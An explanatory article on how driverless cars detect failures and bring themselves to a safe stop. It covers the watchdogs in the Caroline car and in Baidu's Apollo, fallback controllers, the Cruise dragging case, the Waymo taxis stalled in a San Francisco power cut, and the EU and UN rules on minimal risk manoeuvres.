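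Caroline's driving decisions came from hand-written rules, not a trained model. Behaviours such as "stay in lane" and "avoid obstacles" each scored 40 possible curves for the next metre of road, and the car followed the curve with the best weighted total. The watchdogs around this software didn't depend on how it chose a curve, so they could supervise a neural network in the same way.

### From a silent program to the brakes

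Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues (2014), in *Caroline*, describe a chain of watchdogs in which each link supervises the one before:

1. Every program sends a regular heartbeat to a local watchdog on the same computer. If a program goes silent, the local watchdog ends it, along with any programs that depend on it, and restarts them in the right order.
2. A central master watchdog on another computer supervises the local ones. If a whole computer freezes, the car makes an emergency stop and the frozen computer's power goes off and on again.
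3. A gateway on the CAN bus supervises the master and triggers an emergency stop if the master fails.

Nothing supervises the gateway in the same way. Instead, it forms an electrical safety circuit with the emergency buttons on top of the car and the receiver for a remote stop control. While all of them work and nobody requests a stop, the circuit holds a relay open. If the gateway stops working or someone presses a button, the circuit breaks and the relay closes, which has the same effect as pressing the Passat's parking-brake button. When the car is moving, that button also applies the main brakes until the car stops. The car therefore stops if the gateway stops working, and no program has to detect the failure.

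The team built two levels of response because much of its hardware and software was experimental and often unreliable. Restarting a single crashed program fixes a small fault, and an emergency stop deals with a large one.

Caroline could also steer while it braked. The planner always worked out a path long enough for the car to stop at its current speed, so the steering controller had a course to follow even if no new plan arrived. This depends on the computer that runs the steering controller still working.

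The heartbeats check only timing, so no watchdog would have acted if the obstacle behaviour had given its best score to a curve that led into a wall. The remote control and the buttons were the only protection against a bad decision, and they needed a person watching.

### A slow stop or a hard brake

Baidu's Apollo, the driving software that REDriver was built to correct, has a similar two-part arrangement. According to the documentation for Apollo 3.0, a module called Monitor watches the other modules and the hardware, and a module called Guardian acts on its reports. While everything works, Guardian passes the steering, throttle and brake commands to the car unchanged. When Monitor detects a failure in any module, Guardian blocks the commands and stops the car.

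How hard Guardian brakes depends on the ultrasonic sensors, the short-range kind used for parking. If they work and detect no obstacle, Guardian stops the car slowly. If they don't respond, it brakes hard. It also brakes hard if the driver has done nothing for 10 seconds after an on-screen warning of an impending crash. That last rule makes little sense in a driverless car, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in 10 seconds.

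According to *Guardian 安全守护模块*, a Chinese-language guide to the module's code, Guardian runs every 10 milliseconds and blocks the commands if Monitor reports a serious fault or if it receives nothing from Monitor for 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time. A slow stop uses 25% of the braking range and a hard stop uses 50%. An obstacle within 2.5 metres also triggers a hard stop, but the car can stop in that distance only at low speed. If 50% braking slows the car by 5 m/s², for example, it must be travelling at about 18 km/h or less.

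According to the guide, the current code ignores the ultrasonic sensors until engineers realign the hardware. Guardian now brakes hard only when Monitor explicitly requests an emergency stop.

Guardian sets the steering straight ahead in both kinds of stop. If a module crashes while the car is driving at 50 km/h round a bend with a radius of 100 metres, and assuming 25% braking slows it at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 39 metres to stop and ends up about 7 metres outside its path, which could be on the pavement or among oncoming traffic. A hard stop at 5 m/s² takes 19 metres and leaves it about 2 metres off its path, so the gentle stop is more dangerous on a bend. Caroline's stop, 11 years older than Apollo 3.0, was better in this respect because the car kept steering.

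Guardian is a sound way to handle a crashed module on a straight, empty road with a safety driver on board. Like Caroline's chain, it doesn't check whether the driving is safe, so it would forward a command to steer towards a cyclist.

### A fallback that can still drive

An electronic throttle is fail-safe because it can simply stop working. A driverless car at speed needs fail-operational steering and brakes, which keep working after a failure, perhaps less well and for a limited time, so that the car can stay on the road until it stops.

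The safe state for a driverless car is the minimal risk condition. In January 2020, the entry *Minimal risk condition* in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, defined this as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision when the car can't complete its trip. The June 2020 version is weaker, describing a stable, stopped condition that a driver or an automated system brings about "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". A car that stops in the fast lane when it could have reached the hard shoulder could meet the June definition but wouldn't meet the January one.

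Drafters at the United Nations call it a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest name, and they have left the choice of stopping place open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four examples that the draft UN guidance would accept. What the fallback controller has to do differs greatly between them:

| Where the car stops | What the fallback controller needs to do |
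|---|---|
| In its lane | Follow the lane while braking, without hitting anything ahead |
| On the shoulder | Also detect traffic beside and behind the car, and change lanes |
| Off the motorway | Also keep driving to the next exit and handle what comes after it |
| In the nearest parking space | Drive almost as well as the program it replaces |

Even the manoeuvre in the first row takes time. Braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but not violent, a car needs 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop from 108 km/h. Getting from the middle lane to the shoulder might take 20 seconds. During that time the fallback has to steer, brake and detect obstacles, so it needs sensors, power and a computer that the original fault hasn't disabled. It also needs working actuators, because a second program can't help if the only steering motor has failed.

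*Fail-Safe Handling System for Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a patent text, describes an automated driving system that runs on one piece of hardware while a redundant system on another stands by and reads real-time data from the car's components. When the redundant system detects a malfunction, it takes control and chooses a response based on the severity. Despite the title, this is a fail-operational design. *Towards Secure and Safe Applified Automated Vehicles* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) proposes a cheaper watchdog for cars that would run driving apps from outside developers. It would be a privileged process on the car's own operating system, monitoring the surroundings to prevent collisions that an app might cause. It would check more than timing, but an operating system crash could stop both the watchdog and the apps.

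A fallback that perceives its surroundings usually needs neural networks too, which brings back the problem the watchdog was meant to solve. Its job is easier than that of the program it replaces, because it can slow down, need not make progress and has to drive for only a short time. A classical lidar algorithm that detects large obstacles may be enough for stopping in lane, but is much less likely to be enough for changing lanes in dense traffic.

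### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began pulling the taxi over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

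Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of the findings, the software failed to detect where the woman was, wrongly identified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car itself. Together, these errors led the car to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

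None of those causes involves a watchdog, and a watchdog timer would probably have had nothing to detect. Guardian would also have let the commands through unless Monitor had reported a fault. A checker that compares the planned path with obstacles might have approved the manoeuvre too, because a person under the car is not an obstacle in its path.

A driverless car should pull over after a minor side impact, since staying put would block a lane. The company had built this manoeuvre to reduce risk, but it caused the second half of the woman's injuries because the software started it after wrongly assessing the crash.

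A separate safety monitor could have applied a simple rule that the car must not move if it has tracked a person a few metres ahead, registers an impact, and then can't find that person. This would cause some false stops, for instance when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van just as another car bumps the taxi, but a few blocked lanes would be worth accepting. The monitor would need its own record of tracked people, because the error that made the car lose track of the woman could otherwise have erased her from the monitor's data too.

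The Pisa rover had a cruder version of this protection. After a stop in its innermost zone, a person had to acknowledge it before the network could drive again. The same rule would have kept the Cruise car still until someone had looked at a camera image or arrived at the scene.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic. Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer, which added to the congestion.

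By that account, the driving software held the car while it waited for a person, and no watchdog cut off the AI program. The effect on the street was much the same as if one had, because a driverless car was stopped in a junction and was not authorized to leave on its own.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait five minutes in a junction.

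A remote team serves as the fallback for a whole fleet, so an event that affects a whole city can overwhelm the team just when every car needs it. Human drivers don't usually share this weakness, since each car has its own driver. Testing cars one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, so engineers would have to simulate the fleet and the staff together.

The two events call for opposite changes. If every car had to stay still until a person approved, the woman in San Francisco would not have been dragged, but the queue in the power cut would have been longer. Letting cars move again without approval would have cleared the junctions, but that is also how the Cruise car came to drag her. It is more sensible to base the rule on why the car stopped. After an impact, the car should wait for a person's approval, however long that takes. A car that has stopped at a dark traffic light can creep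 across when the junction is empty, and its maker can test that behaviour in advance.

### What regulators require

The European Union has had detailed rules on this since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the automated driving system to diagnose its own faults, judge whether it can still drive, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if it can't. Other requirements cover the stop itself:

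- The car should slow down at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure.
- If the failure affects the steering or the brakes, the manoeuvre has to allow for what still works.
- The system must tell the occupants, any operator and other road users about a major failure at once, for example with hazard lights.
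- The car may leave its stopped condition only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone.
- The system has to record each failure, each minimal risk manoeuvre and each time it reaches the minimal risk condition.

The failure rules don't require a separate watchdog. They define the automated driving system as all the hardware and software that together drive the vehicle, so a manufacturer can diagnose failures with an external watchdog or have the driving software check itself.

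Passengers must also have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The European button sends this request to the automated driving system, which then has to carry out the stop. If the fault is in that system's perception, the faulty program has to find a safe place to stop. The buttons on Caroline avoided this problem by applying the brakes through a relay, whatever the software was doing. But a direct connection to the brakes could stop the car on a railway crossing, so neither design is clearly better. Manufacturers could provide a second, direct control for emergencies.

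The European text would have helped less in the Cruise crash than one might hope. After an accident, the system must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm that the car is safe to operate. The Cruise car did stop, and one could read its pull-over as the required manoeuvre. Its self-checks would have used the same false picture of the crash. The provisions do not explicitly require the car to check whether someone is underneath it before it moves.

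Once a car has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre, the regulation lets an on-board or remote operator ask the automated system to drive it to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. This could clear a junction, provided that an operator is available.

Carmakers could register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under these rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit in March 2026, starting with cars that park themselves. Such cars may not exceed 30 km/h, and testers must show that someone outside the car can override or deactivate the system. The cars must go directly to a minimal risk condition when the system recognises damage or misuse, though this still depends on what damage the system can detect. But if a car only appears to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error, it may carry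 on once it has confirmed where it is.

The UN regulation on automated driving passed its main vote in the UN's vehicle forum in June 2026 but is not yet law. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month. But according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The draft, provisionally numbered 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months.

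The regulation requires automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and they must monitor and report how their cars perform on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a report from the March session, at which Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these processes and on a safety case (a documented argument that the car is safe) than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance, but it also means that two manufacturers could meet the regulation with very different watchdogs.

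Under the same approach, the rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but leave the manufacturer to decide how it gets there and where it ends up. A June proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how the car responds to failures, whether by a fallback, redundant or diverse systems, or switching off automated functions.

In April, SAE, the engineering body behind the widely used levels of driving automation, pointed out a gap in the reporting rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that a manufacturer has to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but not a car that reaches that condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define, or that has conflicts with other road users on the way. A taxi that stops in a junction or endangers someone while pulling over could therefore fall outside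 this reporting item, though an injury would presumably have to be reported on other grounds. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) also proposes guidance that a car leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

Late reporting did harm in the Cruise case because regulators can't correct a dangerous pull-over they don't know about. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that one reason was the state's claim that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

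The United States helped draft a parallel global regulation under a different agreement, which leaves each country to bring the rules into its own law. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the draft, including any conflicts with American standards. A country that decides it can't adopt the rules only has to give notice and explain why. The June vote therefore didn't by itself create any duty for Waymo in San Francisco.

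Most of the EU AI Act's duties don't apply directly to cars, because the Act puts the EU's vehicle approval laws in a separate list. These duties include Article 14, which requires high-risk AI systems to let the person overseeing them interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Commission has to take these duties into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. For now, the stopping requirements for a driverless car in Europe come from the 2022 regulation and its March 2026 amendment, and the reasons the Commission gave for the amendment don't mention the AI Act.
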